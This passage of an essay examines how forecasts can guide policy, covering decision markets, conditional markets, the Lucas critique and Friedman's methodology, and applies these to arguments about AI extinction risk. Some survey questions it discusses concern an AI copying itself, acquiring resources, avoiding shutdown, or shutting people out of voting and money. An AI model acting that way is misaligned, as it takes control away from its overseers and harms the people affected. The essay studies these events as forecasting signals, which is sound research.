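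The refunds give traders a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she corrects only A's forecast, the manager still hires B, her bets on A are refunded, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect to profit from her correction, even though she believes B was the better choice.

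The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm were the first to analyse this problem formally. They found that a manager who consults a single expert and always picks the best-looking option can get the expert to reveal which option that is. But when the manager decides this way using a market with several experts, no scoring rule makes honesty every expert's best move.

Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about that option, their scores depend entirely on matters on which they agree, because nobody will ever see how the option turns out. At least one of them could then report the other's beliefs and expect to do no worse, so the scoring doesn't strictly reward honesty.

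Their repair is to choose at random. The decision-maker gives every action $a$ some probability $d_a$ above zero, draws one, and divides each expert's score by the probability of the action drawn. If $s_a$ is the score an expert would expect for her forecast about action $a$, her total expected score is

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{s_a}{d_a} = \sum_a s_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same score as if the manager had tried every action and graded every forecast, and she can't gain by influencing the decision. A lottery would also remove the bias in the pause example, because governments would pause equally often in dangerous and safe worlds.

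*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that this repair requires the decision-maker to sometimes take an action with a worse forecast. She can make this rarer, but the scores then vary more, because an action with a 1% chance of being chosen has its scores multiplied by 100, and one with a 0.1% chance by 1,000. Her worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. A company might accept this when hiring a developer, but a government that used the method for AI would have to leave some chance of permitting a project that its own forecasters thought might kill everyone.

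*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that earlier work on decision markets assumes that experts don't care what the decision-maker chooses. Employees of AI companies and campaigners for a pause do care, and many of them would give up a good score to get the policy they want.

### Can conditional markets guide policy?

Dynomight argues that markets of the kind Hanson proposed can't measure the effect of a decision. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better under a new chief executive, but have also heard rumours that the chair of the board hates Elon Musk and wants to ruin him. If the chair fired Musk, that would suggest the rumours were true and that she might go on to damage the company. Traders would therefore forecast a lower share price if she fired him, even though they think the firing itself would raise it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*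 made the same general objection in 2015.

Even if the organisers promise to follow the market's choice, prices can favour the worse option, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but contracts on B are worth more because if traders discover that B always lands tails, its price collapses and buyers get a refund.

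Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until then, traders bid B far above A, though the closing prices were right. Dynomight then designed a version in which the error can last until the decision. On any day, the market is as likely to end immediately as it is to reveal coin B. If it ends first, B gets flipped and pays 59 cents on average. If the truth comes out first, B pays $1 or refunds its price $p$. A fair price therefore satisfies

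$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.59 + 0.41p)$$

which gives about 74 cents, against 60 cents for coin A. Choosing B costs only one percentage point here, but a trick coin with a 50% chance of heads would still sell for about 67 cents, and the market would still choose it.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased and that nobody should base decisions on a naive reading of them. He attributes the bias to decisions that depend on information released after traders set the price. To avoid this bias, he would let people with inside information trade, and announce the timing of a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

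The pause example supports Hanson's claim that the bias is avoidable. In the example, governments pause more often in dangerous worlds because they know something that traders don't. If traders knew it too, market prices would imply a risk of 20% with a pause and 30% without one in a dangerous world, and 1% and 2% in a safe one, favouring the pause in both. If governments decided without using their private knowledge, the prices would imply 10.5% with a pause and 16% without, which also favours the pause. But a real decision to pause AI would probably depend on classified briefings and companies' confidential test results. Officials would have to either let people who had seen this information trade on it or ignore it when deciding, and neither seems likely.

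Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, provided that people treat their prices as they would other observational statistics. A good record in ordinary prediction markets supports decision markets less than it may seem to, because ordinary markets don't affect the events they predict, as *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* stresses. People who design decision markets for cryptocurrency projects have found a related weakness. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways someone can raise the price attached to their own proposal without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals.

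### Testing "what if" in simulated worlds

Researchers can also score forecasts whose condition never came true by using simulations, which can be run more than once. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, did this in its FOCUS programme on counterfactual forecasts, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Intelligence analysts rely on such claims whenever they draw lessons from a mistake, for example when a review concludes that they would have avoided a failure if they had double-checked their assumptions. Nobody can rerun the real events to test that conclusion, so IARPA had hundreds of people forecast outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA reports that the programme made analysts better at learning lessons from the past.

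*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does something similar with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight. Forecasters read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and give probabilities for later events. To test forecasts about an intervention, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the altered game continue and score the forecasts against what happens. In two small trials, they switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave its treasury 500 gold. This method directly scores forecasts of P(B | do(A)), which real-world tournaments ordinarily can't do.

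The researchers call these trials demonstrations. Each of the nine AI models they compared did better on average when told of the change than under the baseline wording, but the gains were small. Simulations can also produce many rare disasters, and a companion analysis of the same questions found a serious weakness in forecasting them. For the most distant turns, the model gave each treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half did.

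Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to the real world. Lee and colleagues point out that the game has fixed rules and that its computer opponents don't adapt as people do. A simulation of a superintelligence would have a deeper problem, because its designers would have to decide what the superintelligence could do and what it would want. Those are the main points in dispute, so a forecaster's score would mostly measure how well she guessed the designers' opinions.

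### Forecasts that nobody can score and warnings that work

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Superintelligence can be built for the first time only once, and only survivors could score the forecast.

Scoring rules fail for forecasts of human extinction, because a score can be recorded only if extinction didn't happen. A forecast of probability $p$ then scores $p^2$ under the Brier rule and $-\log_2(1-p)$ under the logarithmic rule. Lower scores are better, and both are lowest at $p = 0$, so someone who cares only about her recorded score should say 0%, whatever she believes. Traders have the same incentive, because nobody can collect on a contract that pays out after everyone is dead. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because reweighting can correct for an action that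 the decision-maker rarely takes, but not for an outcome that nobody ever records. The 2022 tournament instead used what Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, which avoids the problem only by not using outcomes at all.

Survival would still count heavily against anyone who had been 99% sure of extinction, but much less against anyone with a moderate forecast. In the 2023 exchange, the worried group ended at a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics at 0.12%, so the absence of a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only about a third of a bit.

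A warning can also prevent the disaster it describes. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their forecasts during the exchange, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public concern had made governments more likely to coordinate or slow AI down. If warnings help cause such a response, the people who gave them will look worse when their forecasts are scored only by whether the predicted disasters happened. A forecast explicitly conditional on governments doing nothing would become void if governments acted.

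Proper scoring rules assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ of disaster leads governments to act, and that the real probability falls to $0.3(1-p)$. Only a forecast of about 23% remains accurate after it is announced. But the forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by exaggerating the risk and announcing about 28%, because a higher forecast makes disaster less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

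Successful warnings and false alarms can look identical afterwards. One sceptic in the exchange compared the worried group's scenarios to the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing the fault, so the lack of major failures is, by itself, weak evidence that the warning was wrong. Similar computers that nobody repaired would provide better evidence. Likewise, someone who says that a warning about AI worked should be able to point to places or systems where people ignored it and say what went wrong there.

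### Asking nearer questions

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 in time, so the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for earlier events that should change people's forecasts. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would substantially change their estimates of this risk, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. A "conditional tree" links several such events in order and gives the probability of extinction along each branch.

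The researchers ranked questions by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her mind. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If one does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if none does, it will fall to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, those two estimates must average 20%, or she should change her estimate now. Measured in bits, the answer would on average remove about 2% of her uncertainty about catastrophe, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider a relatively high value.

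Eight superforecasters rated the questions from the interviews against popular ones from forecasting websites. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The best question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

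The highest-ranked question for 2030 is whether AI systems will shut many people in some country out of things like voting, their money or the internet. If this happened, the superforecasters would on average multiply their estimates of extinction by about 13, and the experts would roughly double theirs. However, one person's strong opinion raised the question's ranking, and for every question at least one person would learn little or nothing from the answer.

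These scores measure what people expect to find persuasive. A forecaster could rate a question highly and be wrong about its connection to extinction, or refuse to change her mind once the question resolved. McCaslin and colleagues want to check in 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. The researchers also didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so a tree may list good warning signs without showing which ones would be worth preventing. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened four of the questions to the public, paired with the question of extinction, in a series that runs until 2100.

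The 2023 exchange put more effort into finding questions on which the two sides would converge. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and arguing on video calls, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the gap between their median estimates, which had started at 0.10% and 25%, had narrowed only slightly. The table gives the median estimates that each group expected to hold after various events.

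| Event by 2030 | Worried, if it happens | Worried, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find dangerous abilities in an AI | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 40% | 18.9% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 6% | 32.4% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
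| US growth averages over 4% | 25% | 25% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The best question for bringing the groups together, shown in the first row, was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find an AI that can do things like copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, but they gave it only a 1% chance. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

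Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The two sides may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks whether an AI will resist being switched off, a worried forecaster may picture an AI defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless test result that only technically meets the definition.

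Some of the most informative questions were about other people changing their minds. The worried group would respond strongly if respected alignment researchers did so, and the sceptics would respond strongly if superforecasters did. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would see such a change as a sign of important new evidence, rather than that they would simply follow their peers. Even so, no one can learn from these questions what that evidence would be.

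Faster economic growth, a common subject in debates about AI, would change neither group's median estimate. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon after that AI would far surpass people at everything relevant, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help with forecasting and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

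## The Lucas critique: why good forecasts can fail when policy changes

In the 1970s, economists argued about whether a model that forecasts well can also predict the effects of a new policy. Governments used large sets of equations, fitted to past data, both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. One equation was the Phillips curve, which described the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. These models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

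Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the models were no guide to that choice, however well they forecast. People decide how much to work, spend and invest partly by guessing what policy will be. If a government changes its policy, people who notice will change their guesses and their behaviour, so the relations estimated under the old policy will shift. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

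Lucas acknowledged that the idea was older than his paper and credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, among others. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) adds Trygve Haavelmo, who discussed the problem in 1944. These founders of econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, treated shifts in economic relationships as a practical difficulty that might matter in some cases. Lucas turned the problem into a general objection to how economists compared policies.

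### A worked example

Suppose an economy really works like this, where $u$ is unemployment, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Unemployment is 5% when people foresee inflation correctly, and falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what they expected.

For many years inflation varies between 1% and 3%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who can't observe expectations fits a line to the data and gets

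$$u = 6 - 0.5\pi$$

This line forecasts perfectly, giving 5.5% unemployment when inflation is 1% and 4.5% when inflation is 3%. The government then uses it to forecast unemployment at 6% inflation and gets 3%. That is correct in the first year, because people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has higher inflation and no extra jobs.

No one could have predicted the line's failure from its forecasting record. As long as people expected 2% inflation, an economist using the line and one who knew the full equation would have made the same forecasts, so their records give no reason to believe one over the other about 6% inflation.

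A forecaster's predictions can stay fairly accurate after the policy changes. Suppose that each year people's inflation expectations move halfway toward actual inflation, and the forecaster corrects the line by adding the previous year's error.

| Year at 6% inflation | Expected inflation | Actual unemployment | Original line | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
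| 3 | 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 4.75% | 3% | 4.5% |

By the fourth year the corrected line is off by only a quarter of a point, and its errors keep shrinking. But it still implies that if the government raised inflation to 10%, unemployment would fall permanently by two points.

Lucas noticed that practicing forecasters made corrections of this kind, and he thought they were right to. He compared their practice to using a model whose coefficients change randomly over time. In such a model, next quarter's coefficients will be close to this quarter's, so short-term forecasts can be good, but uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts look further ahead.

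Adding past inflation to the equation doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that under the old policy inflation tended to return halfway to 2% each year. People who had noticed this would expect inflation of 1% plus half of last year's rate, and the economist would find that

$$u = 5.5 - 0.5\pi + 0.25\pi_{\text{last year}}$$

If inflation stays at 6%, this equation predicts that unemployment will stay at 4% forever. That is closer to the truth than 3%, but still wrong, because the 0.25 reflects people's experience of a government that brought inflation back down, which the new government doesn't do.

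In these examples only expectations change, but Lucas's own model shows that a new policy can also alter how strongly people respond to a surprise. He imagines suppliers in many separate markets who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. If the price goes up, demand for the product may have risen, which is a reason to produce more. Or prices may be rising everywhere, which isn't. Suppliers judge from experience, and respond to a price surprise with strength

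$$\beta \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and $\beta$ is how readily suppliers would respond if they knew the rise was in their own market alone. If the two variances are equal, suppliers respond half as strongly as $\beta$. If erratic policy then triples $\sigma^2$, they respond only a quarter as strongly. Lucas expected $\beta$ to be reasonably stable, because it depends on things like how easily people can store goods, and saw no reason for $\tau^2$ to vary systematically with policy.

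### What Lucas said about forecasting success

Lucas praised his opponents' "unquestioned success" at short-term forecasting and expected their forecasts to improve. But he argued that the features behind this success are "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation", so comparisons of policy rules using the existing models were invalid regardless of how well the models forecast.

"Unrelated" is a little too strong. The true equation in the worked example also has to fit the old data, so a bad forecasting record would have counted against any economist who claimed to know it. Requiring a good record rules out some wrong theories, but it can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions under the old policy and different ones under the new policy.

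The critique can also make a policy look more effective. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how tax changes affect firms' investment, treating each change as permanent. But a government that uses a tax credit to fight recessions wants firms to think it is temporary, so that they hurry to invest before it ends. Lucas worked through a case in which the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one. With his figures for depreciation and the cost of capital, the credit would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change method implies. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this ratio somewhat.

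Lucas also acknowledged a limit to his own method. If a government makes a series of decisions that follow no announced pattern, people won't know what to expect, and he saw no way for economists to predict their response. He thought economists could evaluate only policy rules that people understand. His alternative to the old models therefore doesn't justify confident claims about every unprecedented event.

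### The warning before the inflation of the 1970s

Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces the motivation for Lucas's paper to 1968 work by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who argued that a permanent change in inflation would not alter the average rate of unemployment. This structural claim served as a conditional warning that if a government tried to hold unemployment down with steady inflation, the benefit would disappear. Because the warning set no date and did not depend on whether any government tried, someone who judged economists in 1968 only by their point forecasts could not have scored it.

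Inflation did rise in the following years. Lucas wrote in 1976 that Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of this inflation, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. After the oil shock of October 1973, inflation and unemployment rose together for several years, although the old curve implied that one would fall as the other rose.

The warning looks very good in hindsight, but the episode supports it less decisively than it seems to, because there was a rival explanation. Many Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, attributed the combination of inflation and unemployment to supply shocks such as the rise in oil prices. More expensive oil can raise both inflation and unemployment without any change in how people form expectations. Alan Blinder, one of these Keynesians, later complained that economists had "jumped like lemmings to the wrong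 conclusion". To separate the two explanations, economists had to look directly for the shift in behaviour that Lucas had warned about.

### Did the relations shift?

Most of Lucas's opponents accepted his logic. Franco Modigliani said he agreed in principle and objected only to how Lucas's side applied it. Edmond Malinvaud thought people would take account of a policy change only if it affected them directly, and complained that Lucas had shown a possibility without testing it. According to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the older Keynesians left the burden of proof with Lucas's side, while younger ones ran the tests themselves.

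Blinder fitted an equation that predicts inflation from unemployment and past inflation. If Lucas was right, the weights on past inflation should have changed when policy did. Blinder found no significant change in them between 1955 and 1987.

Olivier Blanchard studied a sharper change in policy, the Federal Reserve's move in October 1979 to tighten policy and target the money supply instead of interest rates. He took a Phillips curve that a forecasting firm had estimated in 1978 and added the later years one at a time. He found little sign of a shift, at least until 1982, and noted that this could mean either that people had not changed how they formed expectations or that expectations mattered little for wages. But when he examined the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates in the same way, he found that it had shifted, as Lucas would have expected. One plausible reason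 for the difference is that bond traders watch the Federal Reserve closely and can change prices at once, whereas firms and workers renegotiate wages less often.

The two sides disagreed about what would count as an empirical demonstration of the critique. When Stanley Fischer wrote that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support, Lucas replied in a letter that there was "a mountain of evidence". Fischer answered that Lucas had offered "examples, not empirical demonstrations".

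In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article citing Lucas's paper in a large citation index. They found virtually no evidence that substantiated the critique, and many studies whose tests for "super exogeneity" appeared to refute it. These tests check whether a relation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates its explanatory variables changes. Ericsson and Irons illustrated the test with the demand for money in Britain.

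This finding would be more damaging if the test could reliably detect a shift. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, examined the test in a model economy and concluded that it can't detect the critique's relevance in the small samples economists usually have.

### How large a shift should the tests find?

In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated economies in which people look ahead and the critique is true by construction, to see what a shift would look like in real data. He ran each economy for 120 quarters under an estimate of the Federal Reserve's earlier policy and another 120 under an estimate of its later one. He then fitted a model that ignores expectations and tested whether its coefficients had changed. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and policies.

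The test detected a change in only 6% of samples in the median case and 15.8% in the most favourable case. It gives a false alarm in about 5% of samples when people don't look ahead at all. In the median case, a single test therefore has a 94% chance of finding no break if the critique is true and a 95% chance if it isn't, so finding none is less than a fiftieth of a bit of evidence against the critique. Even at the higher detection rate, it is only about a sixth of a bit.

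Rudebusch instead thinks the tests usually found nothing because the shifts in policy were small, since similar tests do find breaks elsewhere, including in the Federal Reserve's own behaviour. In his simulations the coefficients moved too little to matter much. On this view the critique is correct, but using a model that ignores expectations would not have caused large errors about the policy changes America experienced. This depends partly on how sensitive the economy is to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that sensitivity, the test detected one of the shifts 45% of the time. He also warns that a model that survived past changes may still be unsuitable for analysing policies outside that experience.

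His simulations may not capture the 1970s, because two of the early policies he estimated responded so weakly to inflation that they made his model economies unstable, and he strengthened them before running the tests. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, instead used a model in which a weak response allows more than one outcome consistent with people's expectations. When they changed the policy in their model to match the historical change, both the coefficients of the simpler fitted model and the typical size of its errors changed. So how much the critique mattered in this period depends partly on what one assumes about the earlier policy.

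Christopher Sims questioned the set-up of the Lucas critique in 1982. According to Rudebusch, Sims thought it unrealistic to assume that people treat one policy rule as permanent until another suddenly replaces it. People know that governments change course, and they assign probabilities to the rules they might face. A policy that looks new may therefore be one that people already considered possible.

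In the worked example, suppose people know that inflation will be 6% in a random quarter of years and 2% in the rest. They always expect the average, 3%, so the line $u = 6.5 - 0.5\pi$ fits both kinds of year, and an economist can use it to predict unemployment in a year of 6% inflation. The line fails only if the government chooses 6% every year, because people will then stop expecting 3%. If Sims is right, the critique applies to changes that people had not allowed for, and a theorist has to show that the policy is one of them.

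According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the logic of the critique also applies to the method that Lucas and his collaborator Thomas Sargent recommended. Grossman explains the problem by distinguishing counterfactuals from forecasts, and he proposes modelling how policymakers choose policy instead of treating it as determined outside the model.

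### Are "deep" parameters stable?

Lucas's followers tried to escape the critique by building models on "deep" parameters, which describe people's preferences and the available technology. A new central bank policy shouldn't change how patient people are or how much a machine can produce, so a model built on these parameters should still hold after the change, although real models have to be tested against data to see whether they do.

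Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared the two approaches on American data from 1966 to 1997. One model used only past values of inflation, output and interest rates. The others assumed that people have rational expectations, meaning forecasts that make the best use of the available information, and took their equations from theories of how people plan ahead. Estrella and Fuhrer estimated each model twice, first with the same coefficients throughout and then with different ones before and after known changes at the Federal Reserve. They then tested whether the second version fitted significantly better.

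The backward-looking model passed the test for a break in 1979. A mismatch as large as the one Estrella and Fuhrer found would arise about 35% of the time in a stable model. That probability was about one in a hundred trillion for the simplest forward-looking model and 0.15% for a version with more flexible errors. Adjusting for the small sample raised the last figure to 11%, which is no longer strong evidence of a break. When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the change, they rejected the backward-looking model as well, though much less strongly.

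So the models that economists had designed to survive policy changes held up less well than the kind Lucas had attacked. The simplest forward-looking model is not a strong representative of its type, because it fitted the data badly from the start and its failure came entirely from shifts in its constants. But the result still shows that a theoretical foundation doesn't guarantee stability. Estrella and Fuhrer also point out that a model that has been stable through past changes may not be stable through future ones.

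By the 2000s many central banks were using more elaborate descendants of these models. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008) fitted one such model to 184 quarters of American data and let its supposedly fixed parameters drift. The people in the model take this drift into account.

The parameters for price-setting changed a good deal. The model assumes that a fixed share of firms can choose a new price in any quarter. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that firms kept their prices for less time when inflation was rising, as in the 1970s, and for longer when it was falling. This makes sense because leaving a price alone costs a firm more when other prices are rising quickly. But a number the model treats as fixed may then describe behaviour that responds to policy, just as the Phillips curve did. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez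 admit that the drift may also reflect things the model leaves out, such as changes in energy prices.

Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, is not convinced that price-setting changed, but considers the question open. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let only one parameter drift at a time, because estimating more was too hard. When they let price-setting drift, they had to hold the central bank's policy fixed, so what looked like a change in price-setting could have been a change in policy. With Argia Sbordone, Cogley instead let the long-run trend in inflation move and kept the price-setting parameters constant. Their model's forecasts of inflation, measured relative to its trend, had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a much more flexible statistical model. The model also implied that a typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months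 that other researchers had found in records of individual prices.

He also explains why a deep parameter may drift even if the fact it describes is stable. Every model has errors, and its best-fitting parameter values partly compensate for them. A new policy changes which errors matter most, so the best-fitting values change too. For example, the estimated patience of households could change even if households stayed equally patient.

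These newer models have a good forecasting record too. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez mention that economists were finding that the models forecast well even compared with the judgement of central bank staff, though in the same paper they question whether the models' parameters are fixed. Like the models Lucas criticised, these could forecast well while their predictions about a new policy remained in doubt. The paper ends with a 1962 warning from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that calling something "structural" doesn't give anyone a stronger theoretical position.

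### What a theorist who invokes the critique owes

A model's accuracy under an old policy doesn't show that it will forecast well under a new one, and the parameters a theory treats as deep, meaning unaffected by policy, may turn out to change too. The Lucas critique therefore gives a theorist a reason to question a good forecasting record, but it doesn't justify replacing that record with an untested theory. To set the record aside, the theorist has to name a relation that will change, explain why it will, and identify something that will stay fixed. Saying only that things may be different next time isn't enough, because that is true of every new policy and counts equally against the theorist's own predictions.

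It matters which relation a critic expects to break, because a single policy change can disturb some relations and leave others alone. Blanchard tested two relations across the same change at the Federal Reserve. Earlier data remained useful for the Phillips curve he examined but not for interest rates, so dismissing all of it would have been a mistake.

A claim that comes with a reason can be tested before the final outcome is known. In the worked example, unemployment returns to 5% because people come to expect 6% inflation. If that is right, surveys should show expected inflation rising as unemployment goes back up. If people went on expecting 2% and unemployment rose anyway, the old line would still have failed, but the theorist's explanation would be wrong, and the real cause might be something else, such as an oil shock.

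People who invoke the critique can easily forget that predicting the result of a new policy requires something to stay fixed. In the example, the theorist can predict 5% unemployment only because the 5 in the full equation stays the same when the policy changes. If that number could change too, unemployment at 6% inflation might settle at 3%, 5% or 9%. The theorist would have shown that the old forecast lacks support, but would have no reason to expect any particular result. Treating something as fixed also requires evidence, such as its having stayed the same through similar changes in the past.

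Even with all of this, one still has to estimate the size of the shift. Lucas calculated its size for the tax credit, and Rudebusch's simulations suggest that a real shift can be too small to affect a decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the same obligations when they argue that success with AI too weak to kill everyone is little evidence about AI that could. They especially need to say what stays fixed between the two cases, because they predict extinction and not just uncertainty.

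## Whether a mechanism's assumptions have to be true

The case that a superintelligence would be dangerous relies on two simplified pictures of what stays the same as AI gets stronger. In one, a capable agent acts as if it were maximising some measure of how good outcomes are. In the other, training an AI resembles evolution, which produced people who don't want what it selected them for. Neither picture is literally accurate, since no physical machine maximises anything perfectly and neural networks don't reproduce. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much this kind of inaccuracy matters.

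### Friedman's billiard player

Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay, reprinted in Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007), that a theory's assumptions don't have to be true if the theory predicts well. Critics had attacked the standard theory of the firm because businesspeople, when asked, didn't say they calculated the most profitable price and output. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory only by its predictions about the things it was designed to explain. He even wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a lot while leaving out most of the world.

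His best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and does the sums instantly. The player does none of this, and if asked, he may say that he "just figures it out". The predictions still work because a player has to reach much the same result somehow to be an expert.

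Friedman explained firms' behavior in a similar way. A firm may set its prices by habit or even by chance. If this happens to produce close to the maximum profit, the firm will grow. Otherwise, it will lose money and eventually close. The surviving firms will therefore behave as if they had calculated how to maximize profit.

He also argued that nobody can tell whether an assumption is close enough to the truth just by inspecting it. In a vacuum, a body falls $s = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ feet in $t$ seconds, where $g$ is about 32. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. It fails badly for a feather at the same pressure. It also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the pressure is lower, because the ball reaches its top speed long before it lands.

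### Looking under the bonnet

The economist Paul Samuelson objected on logical grounds. According to *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), he treated a theory, its assumptions and its full set of consequences as logically equivalent. If they are, a false assumption means that some of the consequences are false too, perhaps ones that nobody has checked. Correct predictions don't show that the assumptions are true, since false assumptions such as "All metals float on water, and cork is a metal" can correctly imply that cork floats. Samuelson concluded in 1963 that factual inaccuracy is never "anything but a demerit" in a theory (quoted in Ben-Haim, *Positivism, Axioms, and Responsible Decision Making*, 2012).

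Ben-Haim thinks Friedman and Samuelson were both partly right. Aristotle's view that moving things slow down unless something pushes them is closer to everyday experience than the law of inertia, since nobody has ever seen a body coast forever. But the law of inertia predicts far more, so an inaccuracy can be worth accepting even if it is a defect.

Hausman, a philosopher of economics, found the flaw in Friedman's reasoning by applying it to used cars. Since a good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, the reasoning would wrongly imply that the only test is to drive it, and that whatever a mechanic finds under the bonnet is irrelevant. A test drive covers only a small sample of what the car will have to do. A buyer would not need a mechanic if she could test the car's whole future, but since she can't, she learns most from one when she plans to use the car in new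 conditions or when it has broken down.

A sensible mechanic doesn't reject a car because some parts are imperfect. A broken air conditioner, for example, hardly matters in Alaska. There is also less need to inspect a car with a long record, such as a friend's old car that has run for seven years without trouble, though Hausman would still have it inspected before putting it to a new use.

The billiard player example shows why new conditions matter. On a level table, a player who worked from formulas and one who relied on practice would play identically. If someone tilted the table, the first could add the slope to his formulas and keep making his shots, while the second would miss until he had relearned the game.

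The economist Herbert Simon's objection is even closer to the problem with AI. Friedman's defence depends on people being able to check the theory's predictions even if its assumptions are false. But Simon pointed out that nobody had observed whether firms operate at the most profitable point, and that an economist trying to check would be no better at finding that point than the firms were. If the theory was right, it had to be because its claims about individual businesspeople were true, and Simon thought there was overwhelming evidence that they couldn't do the calculations. He wanted economists to replace the false assumptions with true ones and rebuild the theory on those.

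Nobody has observed a superintelligence. Friedman accepted that people sometimes have to judge a theory before a decisive test is possible. They then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the same assumptions have worked elsewhere, and this evidence is stronger the more similar the two cases are. So even on Friedman's view, the assumptions behind AI risk arguments need examining.

### Three ways to use a false assumption

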